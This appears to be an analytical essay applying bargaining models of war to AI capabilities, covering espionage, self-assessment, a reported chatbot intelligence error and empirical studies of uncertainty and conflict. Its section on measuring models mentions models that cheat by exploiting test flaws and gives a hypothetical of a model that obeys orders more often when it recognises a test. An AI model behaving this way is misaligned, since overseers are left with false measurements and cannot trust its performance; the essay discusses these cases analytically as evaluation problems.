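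### Algorithms, copies and military use

A better training method may exist only in code and in the heads of a few researchers. Rivals can learn about it from a published paper or from someone who changes jobs. They can also suspect it when a released model is better than they expected from its developer's hardware, but by then the method may be months old.

It is also hard for a state to observe how many copies of an AI model its rival is running. A trained model is software, and its owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow. A hundred thousand copies could search far more computer networks for weaknesses than a thousand copies with the same test score. An outsider who knows how many chips the owner has can estimate the maximum number of copies, but the owner decides how many chips serve customers and how many do other work, and could change that division quickly in a crisis.

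Military use may be the hardest part to judge. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2025) argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look almost the same and both countries use it throughout their economies and armed forces. An inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about the host country's tanks or aircraft, but an inspector checking what an AI model is for might need to see its algorithms, training data and uses, which could expose military weaknesses and commercial secrets. A state whose strength depends on a flaw in its rival's defences would have particular reason to refuse inspection.

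Vaynman and Volpe also expect AI to make other weapons harder to recognise. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, armed forces quickly turned commercial drones into weapons. Vaynman and Volpe think AI could shorten such conversions from months to hours. A self-steering cargo ship could carry missile launchers and still look like any other. They expect major advances towards AGI to remain fairly visible because private firms want publicity and customers, but warn that a state could hide military work behind this open commercial activity.

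Vaynman and Volpe think governments could make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s, they kept the missiles in hardened underground silos and the space rockets above ground, so observers could easily tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies agree on similar markers for military AI, such as separate hardware or distinct safety procedures. These markers would identify the systems a state admits to having, but a state that wanted to hide a military system could leave them off.

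A rival can still learn something from contracts, exercises and wars. Segal notes that Anthropic's Claude supported American military operations in Iran. But use in one operation does not show how widely the forces use the model or how much it helps them. The Cipher Brief article says that the American military can take more than a year to certify a supplier and its model. If so, this delay can be longer than most estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models. A country with slightly weaker models could have stronger AI-enabled forces if it deployed them faster.

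### What governments know about their own firms

During the Cold War, governments generally knew what was in their own nuclear arsenals. Companies hold much of the equivalent knowledge about AI. Segal compares more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024 with about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025. He argues that the leading developers understand their systems better than regulators do, so a sudden advance could surprise a government. CAISI was able to test closed American models with some of their safeguards removed only because the developers gave it access.

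A government may therefore be unable to describe its own country's AI accurately to a rival, even if it wants to and the firms' internal tests are right. The rival may not believe that the government knows so little. For example, DeepMind, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, developed AlphaGo, a program that achieved superhuman play at the board game Go. According to Xiao (2025), quoted in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), Chinese military researchers interpreting AlphaGo "viewed private firms' capabilities as an extension of state capabilities".

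This view has some basis. The US Department of Defense has awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and a government could take closer control of such firms in a crisis. But the relationship can break down, and Segal describes how Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over surveillance and autonomous weapons in late 2025 and early 2026. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk while Claude was still supporting operations in Iran. An analyst in Beijing could take this as evidence either that American forces depended on the model or that they might soon lose it.

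American officials face the same difficulty with China, whose policy of military-civil fusion is meant to speed the flow of commercial technology to the armed forces. The House Homeland Security Committee's report includes an annex on the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force and Zhipu (now Z.ai). Such links are evidence of military interest, but they do not show how much of a firm's capability the military can use.

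### Could spies fill the gap?

Someone inside a leading developer could report how good its unreleased model is, how many copies of that model the developer runs, and when it expects the next advance. Governments presumably know more about each other's AI than they publish, and the House Homeland Security Committee report has a classified annex.

How much a spy helps depends on how reliable the spy is. In the running example, A puts the probability that B is strong at 0.3 and makes a low offer that carries a 30 per cent risk of war. Suppose a spy identifies B's type correctly four times out of five. If the spy reports that B is strong, A should raise its estimate to about 0.63, which is just above the threshold of 0.6, so A makes the safe offer. War now happens only when the spy mistakes a strong B for a weak one, and the risk falls to 6 per cent.

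If the spy is right only three times out of four, the same report raises A's estimate to about 0.56. A still makes the low offer, and the risk of war remains 30 per cent. Test scores and satellite images can also improve a government's estimate without changing what it does. Even the better spy raises A's average payoff only from 0.65 to about 0.656, so a government that thought only of its own bargaining position might not pay much for intelligence that would prevent most of the wars.

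Espionage also usually informs only one side. Japan's good intelligence in 1904 did not correct Russia's overconfidence. A state that reveals what its spies have learned risks losing the spies, and its rival can feed them false information.

Spying can also change the balance it is meant to measure. Rendall and colleagues mention the argument that espionage could make any lead short-lived. If a spy steals a model's weights, the follower may catch up while the leader still believes it is months ahead. They also warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already penetrated its computer systems. Such a breach would make the follower's estimate of the balance more accurate and the leader's less so.

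## Can a state misjudge its own AI-enabled strength?

The bargaining models described so far assume that state B knows whether it is strong or weak. That is reasonable for an army that has trained with the same tanks for years. But an army that has just adopted a new AI system may know little more than its rival does about how the system will perform in a war. The effect of this ignorance on the likelihood of war depends on whether both sides share it and on what each thinks the other knows.

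### When neither side knows B's type

In the running example, A wins with probability 0.4 against a strong B and 0.7 against a weak one, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Suppose that B has never tested its AI-enabled forces, and that both governments put the probability that B is strong at 0.3. Both then put A's chance of winning at 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.61, and B's at 0.39. War is worth 0.29 to B, so B accepts an offer of 0.29 and A keeps 0.71. There is no risk of war, because B accepts this offer whether it is actually strong or weak.

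Next, suppose B tests its forces and keeps the result secret, but A knows the test took place. A's best offer is now 0.2, which a weak B accepts and a strong B rejects, so the risk of war rises from 0 to 0.3. If B instead publishes the result and A believes it, A offers just enough to satisfy B, and the risk returns to 0.

| Who knows B's type | What A offers | Chance of war | A's average payoff | B's average payoff |
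|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state | 0.29 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Only B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| Both states | 0.2 or 0.5 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.29 |

A state's private knowledge of its own strength can therefore lead to a worse outcome than if neither state knew that strength. In this example, the knowledge doesn't even help B, because A makes the only offer and never gives B more than A thinks it must.

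B does gain if it can hide that it ran the test, because A then still offers 0.29. A weak B takes the offer, although it would have settled for 0.2, and a strong B fights. B's average payoff rises to about 0.35, and the risk of war is again 0.3. This gives B a reason to test in secret and A a reason to suspect that it did.

If A is wrong to suspect that B has run tests, the outcome is worse still. A offers 0.2 because it thinks B knows its own type and is probably weak. But a B that has not run tests expects 0.29 from war, so it is certain to refuse and fight. B could say that it has not run tests, but a weak B that had run them would say the same in the hope of getting 0.29. In this example, A should offer 0.29 unless it is more than about 76 per cent sure that B has run tests.

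This is a poor argument for leaving weapons untested, since an untested system may fail or cause an accident. Also, shared ignorance keeps the peace only if the two governments make similar guesses.

### When two governments draw different conclusions

Suppose B firmly believes that its untested AI works, and A firmly believes that it does not. A puts its own chance of winning at 0.7, and B puts its own at 0.6. These add up to 1.3, which exceeds 1 by more than the total cost of war (0.2), so no division satisfies both. This can happen even if neither government has a secret, because each could read the other's analysis in full and still think it mistaken.

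Underconfidence has the opposite effect. If B is strong but thinks it is weak, and A knows the truth, A puts its own chance of winning at 0.4 and B puts its own at 0.3. Both will then accept any division that gives A between 0.3 and 0.8, although B may concede far more than it needs to.

A state's prior is the belief it holds before it receives any private information. Most models, including Fey and Ramsay's of 2007, give both states the same prior. The political scientists Alastair Smith and Allan Stam dropped this assumption in *Bargaining and the Nature of War* (2004). In their model, two states openly disagree about how a war would go, and their beliefs converge as they watch the results of battles. The defence of this approach is that rationality determines how a state should revise its beliefs when evidence arrives, but not which beliefs it should start with. Two general staffs with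 different theories of what wins wars could study the same exercise and reach different conclusions without either making an error of logic.

Critics object that a rational state should learn from its rival's confidence. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people with the same prior cannot disagree once their estimates are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. His proof assumes a common prior, so it doesn't refute Smith and Stam. But A still has to explain why competent analysts in B's capital disagree with A's analysts. Unless A has reason to think its analysts are better, it should move at least partway towards B's view.

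A small change in each state's estimate would be enough to make a deal possible. A thinks it would win with probability 0.7, while B thinks A would win with probability 0.4. If each moves one sixth of the way towards the other's estimate, the gap shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2, and any further movement creates a range of deals that both prefer to war. For the disagreement to cause war, both governments must therefore almost ignore each other's opinion. They may do so because a weak rival would also act confident. Differing priors may thus describe real governments well, even if a perfectly reasonable government would not keep them.

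Evidence that both sides can see would also help. Suppose each government holds its initial belief as firmly as if it had watched ten battles, with A counting seven wins for itself and B counting only four for A. Each new battle that both observe adds the same result to both tallies. After n new battles, their estimates of A's chance of winning differ by 3 / (10 + n), regardless of who won them. The gap falls to 0.2 after five battles, and the sixth opens a range of deals that both sides would accept. If their initial beliefs were as firm as a hundred battles would make them, opening that range would take more than fifty new battles.

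Governments have decades of shared evidence about tanks and aircraft, but very little about armies that depend on advanced AI. Developers also replace their models within months, so last year's evidence may not apply to this year's forces.

### Can a country measure its own models?

A state can test its own models with much better access than its rivals have, but it may still misjudge its strength. Rendall and colleagues describe assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and often wrong, and the results can depend heavily on the testers' choices.

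Testers have to decide, for example, how to count runs in which a model cheats by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks, cheats on 30 and fails the other 20. Its score is 50 per cent if the testers count cheating as failure and 80 per cent if they count it as success. If they leave out the 30 tasks, the score is 50 out of 70, or about 71 per cent.

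Better access to the model would not show which score is right, because that depends on what the testers want to know. It is not obvious how to count cheating for military purposes. A trick that fools a scoring program may be useless against a rival's network, but the skill needed to find the trick could be useful in a cyber attack.

Results also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to its task and manages its memory. A harness that keeps notes from earlier steps can help a model finish a long task it would otherwise fail. A developer may test its model with a harness designed for it, but an army needs to know how the model performs with the software its own units will use, which may be worse.

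Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Suppose a model recognises four tests out of five, and follows its orders 99 per cent of the time when it recognises a test and 90 per cent of the time otherwise. Testers would measure a failure rate of 2.8 per cent, but the rate in real use would be 10 per cent. Running more tests of the same kind would make them more confident in the wrong number. A model could also do worse on tests it recognises, and its owner would then underrate it.

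No comprehensive measure shows how well and how reliably leading models perform across different uses, according to Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, in its summary of an article by two analysts in The National Interest. The analysts also note that private firms developed more than 90 per cent of the most notable advanced models in 2025. A government judging its country's strength therefore has to combine many partial measurements, mostly of systems it did not build.

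### From test scores to military results

Even a perfect test of a model would not show how much it adds to a state's military power. *Beyond Targeting*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a demonstration by the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. Using the Maven Smart System, software that helps commanders select targets, a team of 20 did work that had needed 2,000 people in 2003. This large gain in speed and manpower does not show how many of the targets were correct, or whether striking them faster would win a war.

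The 2026 war with Iran gave the United States some evidence from real use of military AI. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes an investigation into a missile strike on an Iranian school in late February, which killed an estimated 120 children. According to the Los Angeles Times report it cites, investigators found that someone had missed an intelligence analyst's note and that several computer systems did not share information. These two central failures did not concern the AI model's ability.

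Such failures can matter more than a better model. Suppose a strike succeeds only if the model identifies the target correctly, the database is up to date and any warning reaches the right officer. If these conditions are independent and have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9, the strike succeeds about 77 per cent of the time. A model that was correct 99 per cent of the time would raise this only to about 80 per cent. A government that judged its forces by the model's score would overestimate the improvement.

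Exercises can uncover some of these weaknesses, but they can't fully reproduce an enemy who is trying to make the system fail. Rendall and colleagues cite extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate the most advanced models. A rival that knows of such a method has good reason to save it for a war, so a system might do well in every peacetime exercise and still fail when fighting starts. Some operations are also almost impossible to rehearse. In their edited collection, Kreps and colleagues give this as one of Fearon's reasons for doubting that AGI could reliably disarm a nuclear power.

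Better AI might also help governments judge their own strength. In the same collection, Kreps suggests that AGI could improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings. Rendall and colleagues mention that AI might be less prone to the emotions and mental limitations that distort human decisions. But they warn that it might overlook things that people grasp intuitively, and that leaders who fail to recognise its limits may rely on it too much in a crisis.

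### The report about a Chinese ship

An incident in spring 2026 shows how this could happen. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed it for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated through the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military began preparing to intercept the ship.

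The Indian Express article *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* gives more of CNN's account, which relied on four anonymous sources. In that account, an analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot classified intercepts and public information, including details from the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons components, and the analyst used AI again to turn this finding into an intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely, discovered the mistake and called off the operation.

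CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The ship's name and the exact date are not public either, according to Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino*. One source said that the report "almost started a war", but Perfil points out that there is too little public evidence to tell whether boarding the ship would have led to a clash. The Pentagon would not discuss the case. An official told The Daily Beast that the department was committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs" (*Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*).

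Three Democratic senators have asked for inspectors general to investigate. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material they released does not independently establish what happened. For now, the story depends on CNN's sources, and the many articles that repeat it do not confirm it independently.

If CNN's account is right, the near miss happened because American officials misjudged the reliability of their own intelligence, which now depended partly on a chatbot, and not because bargaining failed. Nothing in the account suggests that the United States and China were negotiating over the cargo or that China had misrepresented it.

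Suppose that one ship in a thousand carries nuclear weapons components, and that a chatbot flags 99 per cent of those ships. If it also wrongly flags one innocent ship in a hundred, only about 9 per cent of the ships it flags are carrying components. If it wrongly flags only one innocent ship in ten thousand, the figure is about 91 per cent. Officials who think the chatbot has the lower error rate when it has the higher one will treat a flagged ship as an urgent threat when they should first check it.

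The format of the finished report may have made the error harder to notice. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* explains that the analyst used AI to put the finding into the standard format of an official intelligence report, which military decision-makers are used to trusting. They presumably came to trust such reports when people researched and wrote them.

The officials who stopped the operation were also part of the system, so the system as a whole was more reliable than the chatbot. It is harder to say how often such checks succeed. One of CNN's sources said that similar AI errors had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community. According to the Daily Beast, different parts of the government use different tools and have no single standard for verifying the output. An American official would therefore have no single error rate for judging how far to trust AI-assisted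 intelligence. Under a strategy announced in January 2026, the Pentagon aims to give AI tools to about three million military and civilian staff.

A mistake of this kind could still lead to a crisis in which the bargaining problem mattered. If American forces had boarded the ship, China would have had to decide whether the boarding was an error or deliberate. Washington could have blamed a chatbot, but it would have had reason to give the same excuse for a deliberate provocation.

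### Could doubt about one's own systems restrain states?

A government that distrusts its own systems may be less willing to fight. Fearon makes a related point about cyber espionage in his essay for the collection by Kreps and colleagues. A state that cannot rule out that a rival has secretly penetrated its networks has less confidence that its own military operations will work. This worry may restrain both sides.

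This restraint could prevent the war in the example of differing beliefs, where A put its chance of winning at 0.7 and B put its chance at 0.6. Suppose each government now thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the other has penetrated its systems, and that such a breach would halve its own chance of winning. A's estimate falls to 0.63 and B's to 0.54, which add up to 1.17 instead of 1.3, so both sides would rather accept a division that gives A between 0.53 and 0.56 than fight.

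But each side may also have penetrated the other. If A knows that it has access to B's networks and therefore puts its own chance of winning above 0.66, no deal is acceptable to both sides. Fearon's argument works best when governments give more weight to possible intruders in their own systems than to their own access to the rival's. It also requires them to allow for a breach before they find one, since a state that does not suspect a breach will be too confident.

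Leaders may also come to doubt the information they receive, as well as their state's weapons. In Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026), Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, says that hostile actors with simple AI tools are undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. A leader who distrusts such information may hesitate to respond to an alarming report with an attack, but may also disbelieve a true report that the rival is not preparing to attack.

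## Does uncertainty about relative power predict war?

Bargaining models imply that states should fight more often when one knows something about its strength that the other does not. Testing this directly would require knowing how each government rated its chances before every crisis and in every year without one. Historians have found such estimates for a few cases, such as the Japanese chief of staff's estimate of even odds in 1904, but not for thousands of pairs of states over two centuries. Researchers therefore use something observable that they expect to correlate with uncertainty.

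### Stand-ins for what leaders believed

Some studies use proxies for uncertainty that are only distantly related to hidden military strength. Rider's *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* (2013) treats a new leader's first years as a time of high uncertainty, presumably because rivals have not yet seen how the leader behaves. It finds that arms races are most likely when uncertainty is high and the stakes are important, as in rivalries over territory. But a new leader mostly makes a state's resolve harder to judge, since its army is the same as before, and the study examines arms races rather than wars. *Domestic uncertainty, third-party resolve, and international conflict* (2018) argues that uncertain domestic politics in third states makes rivals more likely to form inconsistent estimates of each other's capabilities and resolve, and so more likely to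 fight.

Uncertainty can also be shared or one-sided. Two people betting on a coin toss don't know who will win, but they agree about the odds. In the running example, shared uncertainty of this kind carried no risk of war. The risk appeared only when B knew its type and A did not. A researcher whose proxy measures shared uncertainty is therefore not testing the theory, and may well find that uncertainty is associated with peace.

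Kaplow and Gartzke (2021), in *The Determinants of Uncertainty in International Relations*, complain that the field offers little guidance on where uncertainty about military power comes from. They examine factors that could make a government's assessment of military capabilities more or less valid. Without work of this kind, researchers who use a proxy for uncertainty have to assume it reflects what leaders believed, so a failed test could mean that either the theory or this assumption is wrong.

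Even a perfect stand-in would leave most wars hard to predict. Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* argues that the rationalist explanation of war itself limits what anyone can know about when wars begin. In a hundred crises identical to the running example, with B strong in thirty, A would make its low offer every time and thirty wars would follow. An analyst with A's information could predict the number of wars but not which crises would produce them. If public data identified the thirty strong Bs, A could use the same data and would offer each one 0.5. The cause of war is therefore in the error term, the part of the outcome that a statistical model cannot explain. Researchers can still ask whether wars are more frequent under conditions that make private information more likely, but they should not expect to forecast individual wars well.

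Alam's *Uncertainty and International Conflict* proposes estimating uncertainty from the pattern of conflicts instead of choosing a stand-in for it. Her model contains two partly observable processes, one of which produces information problems. Such models are difficult to estimate because different combinations of probabilities can produce the same rate of conflict. For example, conflict occurs in 4 per cent of cases if information problems arise in 40 per cent of cases and lead to conflict 10 per cent of the time, or if they arise in 10 per cent of cases and lead to conflict 40 per cent of the time. To distinguish these possibilities, a researcher needs a factor that affects only one process, and has to defend that choice.

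Laboratory experiments avoid the problem because the experimenter assigns the private information and knows who has it. *A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism* cites one by Tingley and Wang on how people update their beliefs in games where each side knows something the other does not. Experiments suit Fearon's question of whether leaders treat a rival's firmness as evidence of its strength. But volunteers playing for small sums differ from governments with general staffs, and experimenters cannot reproduce the losses of war.

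### Do equally strong states fight more?

Reed (2003), in *Information, Power, and War*, used equality of power as his stand-in for uncertainty. Starting from a one-offer game much like the running example, he argued that private information matters most when two states are about equally strong, so militarised conflict should be more likely near equality. His statistical analysis supported this prediction.

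A simple calculation shows why equality might have this effect. Suppose A's chance of winning is its forces divided by the total forces of both sides. A has 100 units, and B has either 90 or 110. A's chance is then about 0.53 or 0.48, a difference of 0.05. Now suppose B is much weaker and has either 9 or 11 units, which is the same proportional uncertainty. A's chance is about 0.92 or 0.90, a difference of less than 0.02. Under the rule from the running example, with a total war cost of 0.2, A risks a low offer against the near-equal B if it thinks the probability that B has 110 units is below 20 per cent. Against the weak B, the probability of 11 units must be below about 8 per cent, so the same proportional error about a rival's forces is more dangerous between equals.

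But two equally strong states also each have a real chance of winning. Suppose winning is worth 1 to a state and it would lose 0.1 by fighting. With a 10 per cent chance of victory, it expects to gain nothing from war, so its threats are empty and it has little reason to make them. If its chance rises to 50 per cent, war is worth 0.4 to it, and it can press a demand. Its rival may know all this and give way. Researchers would still record the threat as a militarised dispute, even though neither side had any private information. States also often become equal because one of them is catching up, and a shift in power can cause war for a different reason.

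A researcher could separate these explanations by comparing pairs of equally powerful states that know each other's forces well with equally powerful pairs that do not. The well-informed pairs should have disputes much less often if equality is dangerous because of private information, but about as often if it is dangerous because both sides can hope to win. Even a strong correlation between equality and disputes cannot distinguish the two explanations by itself.

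### How well do researchers measure power?

For a test based on equality, researchers also need to identify which states were equally strong. Most conflict researchers use the Composite Indicator of National Capability (CINC), which combines a country's share of the world total in six things: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, population and urban population. The index goes back to a 1972 study by Singer, Bremer and Stuckey of uncertainty and wars between major powers from 1820 to 1965. The usual measure of relative power, the capability ratio, is one state's score divided by the sum of both states' scores.

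Very different countries can get the same score. Suppose one country has 20 per cent of the world's population, urban population and soldiers, but 2 per cent of its military spending, steel production and energy use. Another has 4 per cent of each of the first three and 18 per cent of each of the last three. If the six shares count equally, both countries score 11 per cent and the capability ratio between them is one half, but few generals would expect each side to have an even chance of winning a war.

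Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that the capability ratio was "barely better than random guessing" at predicting who wins militarised disputes. They then used machine learning to build a replacement, the Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score, from the same underlying data. Several statistical models found the combinations of the six components that best predicted past outcomes, whereas the ratio adds the components up in a fixed way. They describe the DOE score as an order of magnitude better than the capability ratio, but because the ratio was so close to guessing, the new score may still leave a lot unexplained. If the ratio removed 2 per cent of the errors that a guesser makes, for instance, a score ten times as good would remove only 20 per cent.

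The DOE score predicted dispute outcomes much better than the old ratio did, using the same disputes and the same raw data, so the ratio left out useful information. Bargaining theory may still explain part of the ratio's poor performance. When one state is plainly stronger, the weaker one should give way before a dispute begins, so the disputes that do occur will tend to be those whose outcome was hard to foresee. Even a good measure of power could therefore predict their outcomes badly.

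A bad measure of power usually makes real effects look smaller. Suppose that equally powerful pairs of states have a dispute in 4 years out of 100, unequal pairs have one in 2 years out of 100, and the two groups are the same size. If the capability ratio puts 40 per cent of each group in the wrong category, the pairs that look equal will have disputes in 3.2 years out of 100 and the pairs that look unequal in 2.8, so the difference shrinks from 2 years to 0.4. If the mistakes are not random, for example because the ratio overstates the power of populous countries, which also have more disputes, the measure can show an effect that does not exist or reverse a real one.

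Carroll and Kenkel show that a conclusion about power and conflict can depend on how power is measured. When they reran a 2008 study by Reed and three colleagues, *War, Power, and Bargaining*, they found instead that conflict was always most likely when the state with the smallest share of the benefits had a preponderance of power. In the bargaining model, that state can expect much more from war than it currently has. The finding fits the idea that such a state will threaten its rival, but it links conflict to unequal power and has little to do with private information. It also concerns the 2008 article, not Reed's 2003 test. Still, the choice of measure could also change the results of any study that uses the capability ratio to identify equally powerful states.

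The DOE score also usually fitted the data better in 18 other studies that included power only as a background factor. These studies, listed in Kenkel and Carroll's replication record, include work on trade and peace, border agreements and the laws of war. The improvement also held for cases that were not used to fit the models, which makes it less likely that the machine learning had simply overfitted the data.

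Besides the problems with measuring power, similar questions about relative power can give results that seem to conflict. In the online textbook chapter *The Balance of Power and War*, Williams used CINC scores and data on confrontations between states from 1816 to 2014. He found that the stronger a state was relative to another, the more likely it was to start a confrontation with it. He also found that unequal pairs of states were less likely to have a confrontation at all. He treats these results as contradictory and admits that he cannot explain them.

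Confrontations may be more common between equal states even if the stronger state in an unequal pair is the most likely to start one. Suppose that each of two equal states starts a confrontation in 1 per cent of years, giving 2 per cent for the pair. In an unequal pair, the stronger state might start one in 1.2 per cent of years and the weaker in 0.3 per cent, giving 1.5 per cent. The unequal pair then has fewer confrontations, although its stronger member starts more than any of the other three states. Equality would be dangerous mainly because both states are willing to start a confrontation, which fits the idea that each has some hope of winning.

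Either way, Williams found a small effect. He estimates that a state with ten times its rival's CINC score has about 21 per cent higher odds of starting a confrontation than a state equal to its rival. If the equal state had a 3 per cent chance of starting one in a given year, the stronger state's chance would be about 3.6 per cent. Sharing a border multiplies the odds by about 23. Williams concludes that theories about the balance of power explain little of the variation in conflict, although the weak effect may be partly due to flaws in the CINC scores.

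### When nobody knows who will join in

In *System Uncertainty, Risk Propensity, and International Conflict among the Great Powers*, Huth, Bennett and Gelpi (1992) consider the states around two rivals as well as the rivals themselves. Their data cover rivalries among nine great powers, including Britain, France, Japan and China, between 1816 and 1975. They define a great-power rivalry as a relationship with periodic military and diplomatic challenges to a disputed status quo, and they study whether one rival starts a militarised dispute with the other.

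Their stand-in, "system uncertainty", is how hard it is to foresee a war's outcome given the structure of the international system. Grantome's summary of a research grant on the subject links this uncertainty to the number and relative power of states and alliances. If states A and B each have 10 units of force and no one else can intervene, A's chance of winning is 0.5. If an outsider with 5 units may join either side, A's chance could be 0.6 or 0.4. With two such outsiders, it could range from about 0.33 to 0.67.

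Huth and colleagues expected the effect of uncertainty to depend on leaders' attitude to risk. Suppose neither A nor B has private information, and a war will bring each side either 10 or 90 per cent of the prize, with equal chances. A cautious leader might think this no better than a certain 40 per cent, and a gambler might think it as good as a certain 64 per cent. If fighting also reduces each side's payoff by the equivalent of 10 per cent of the prize, two cautious leaders would both prefer any division that gives each more than 30 per cent. Two gamblers would each demand more than 54 per cent, which is impossible, so uncertainty could lead them to war without any private information. Fearon's argument that a peaceful division always exists assumed that leaders do not enjoy gambling, and the 1992 study by Huth and colleagues partly tests what happens when leaders differ in this respect.

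Huth and colleagues found that, in addition to the factors in their main hypothesis, arms races, shifts of power between rivals, and the rivals' past and current disputes affected dispute initiation. Nuclear weapons did not seem to have a systematic effect. Attitudes to risk are as hard to observe as beliefs about strength, so the study relies on proxies for both. Nine great powers also provide few independent cases, because a change in the structure of the system affects all of them at once. The effects of that change are then hard to separate from those of other changes in the same period.

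Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub studied the same kind of uncertainty in 2016 but found that greater uncertainty about the outcome of a war went with less conflict. According to Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017), they counted every state that might matter to a conflict between two others and gave more weight to more powerful states. They also built a regional version, which includes states in the rivals' part of the world, all major powers and any state that borders either rival.

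This result is consistent with the theory that uncertainty causes war, because the bargaining model predicts it when both sides share the uncertainty and dislike risk. Each side then values war less, so the range of divisions both would accept grows. The result does count against the claim that uncertainty in general makes war likely. Alternatively, regions with many powerful outsiders may be peaceful because those outsiders intervene to stop wars, or because attackers fear them, and not because the outcome is hard to predict.

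### Secret alliances

In another 2016 paper, *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict*, Bas and Schub came closer to measuring private information. They used secret alliances, which strengthen a state without its rival knowing, to study the onset of conflict between states. Many treaties that governments once concealed are now public, so researchers can compare what a state knew about its own support with what its rival could have known.

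Suppose A and B appear equally strong, and each would lose 0.1 of the value of what they dispute by fighting. Each has a secret ally that would raise its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.65, and neither knows about the other's ally. Both put their chances at 0.65, so each demands at least 0.55. Their estimates add up to 1.3, and no division satisfies both. This is mutual optimism in the strict sense, with a specific secret on each side that later readers can check. If both alliances became public, each estimate would return to 0.5 and the two sides could agree on a division. If only A has a secret ally, the estimates add up to 1.15, and both sides would accept any division giving A between 0.55 and 0.6.

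Bas and Schub concluded that mutual optimism is a cause of conflict. They used secret alliances as a proxy for private information, which is much better than using equality of power because one side knows about a secret alliance and the other doesn't. But a state that expects or plans a war has good reason to look for a secret ally, so the treaty and the war could both result from the same hostility.

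A secret ally also makes a state stronger, and the state might act more boldly for that reason alone. Comparing secret alliances with public ones between similar partners would help test this. If conflicts are equally common after both, the extra strength probably explains them. If they are more common after secret alliances, secrecy probably matters. The evidence would still be incomplete, because nobody can count alliances that were never revealed, and rivals' spies may have known about some that historians count as secret.

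### What spy satellites changed

Spy satellites reduce private information, unlike secret alliances, which add to it. Muszyński-Sulima (2023) argues in *Cold War in Space* that military satellites gave the United States and the Soviet Union unprecedented amounts of information about each other and ended the early Cold War's lack of intelligence. If ignorance of a rival's forces causes conflict, satellites should have made conflict less likely.

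*Spying from Space* (Early and Gartzke, 2021) compared militarised conflicts between countries from 1950 to 2010 and found significantly less conflict where governments operated reconnaissance satellites. Early and Gartzke explain in Good Authority, a political science website, that satellites make it difficult for one country to surprise another. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, they call the effect "profoundly stabilising" and expect commercial satellite images to further reduce the likelihood of major conventional wars. They acknowledge that their analysis covers only about a decade in which good commercial images were widely available.

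Their explanation is about surprise, which differs from disagreement over strength. In an earlier example, A won with probability 0.75 if it attacked first and 0.5 if B did, and no division satisfied both sides. Suppose satellites give enough warning to change these figures to 0.7 and 0.55. A now refrains from attacking if its share is above 0.6, and B refrains if A's share is below 0.65, so the two can settle even though neither has learned anything about which is stronger. The calm that Early and Gartzke found could come entirely from this smaller advantage of attacking first, in which case it would be only weak support for the idea that private information about power causes war.

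States with satellites also tend to be rich and well armed, and several have nuclear weapons. Any of these might discourage an attack. Huth and colleagues found that nuclear weapons had no systematic effect on great-power disputes, which slightly weakens the nuclear explanation, but most of the period they studied came before 1945. Satellites might also have spread alongside other changes in the Cold War.

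Hostility produces a bias in the opposite direction. Governments point their satellites mainly at countries they fear, and they would have more disputes with those countries even without surveillance. Suppose that surveillance halves the yearly chance of a dispute, from 20 to 10 per cent between hostile states and from 2 to 1 per cent between friendly ones. If 80 per cent of the pairs that watch each other are hostile but only 10 per cent of the other pairs are, the watched pairs will have disputes in 8.2 per cent of years and the others in 3.8 per cent. A researcher who simply compared the two groups would conclude that surveillance more than doubles the risk.

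This makes Early and Gartzke's result more convincing with respect to hostility and less so with respect to wealth and military strength. The most convincing comparison would follow the same pairs of states before and after one of them launched its first satellite. Even that would leave some doubt, because a state's reasons for developing satellites may also change how it behaves towards its rivals.

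Losing surprise does not always stop an attacker. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 after commercial satellites had photographed its build-up for months. The images showed where the tanks were, but not how well either army would fight or how firmly Ukraine would resist. Moscow still seems to have misjudged the war, although a single case does not refute a statistical tendency.

### Disputes and wars

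Most of these studies count militarised disputes or something similar. The usual definition includes threats and displays of force, such as moving warships towards a rival's coast, as well as fighting. Researchers commonly require at least a thousand battle deaths to call a conflict a war, so wars are a small and unusual part of the data. According to Powell's figures, fewer than one war between states began every two years, on average, from 1816 to 1985.

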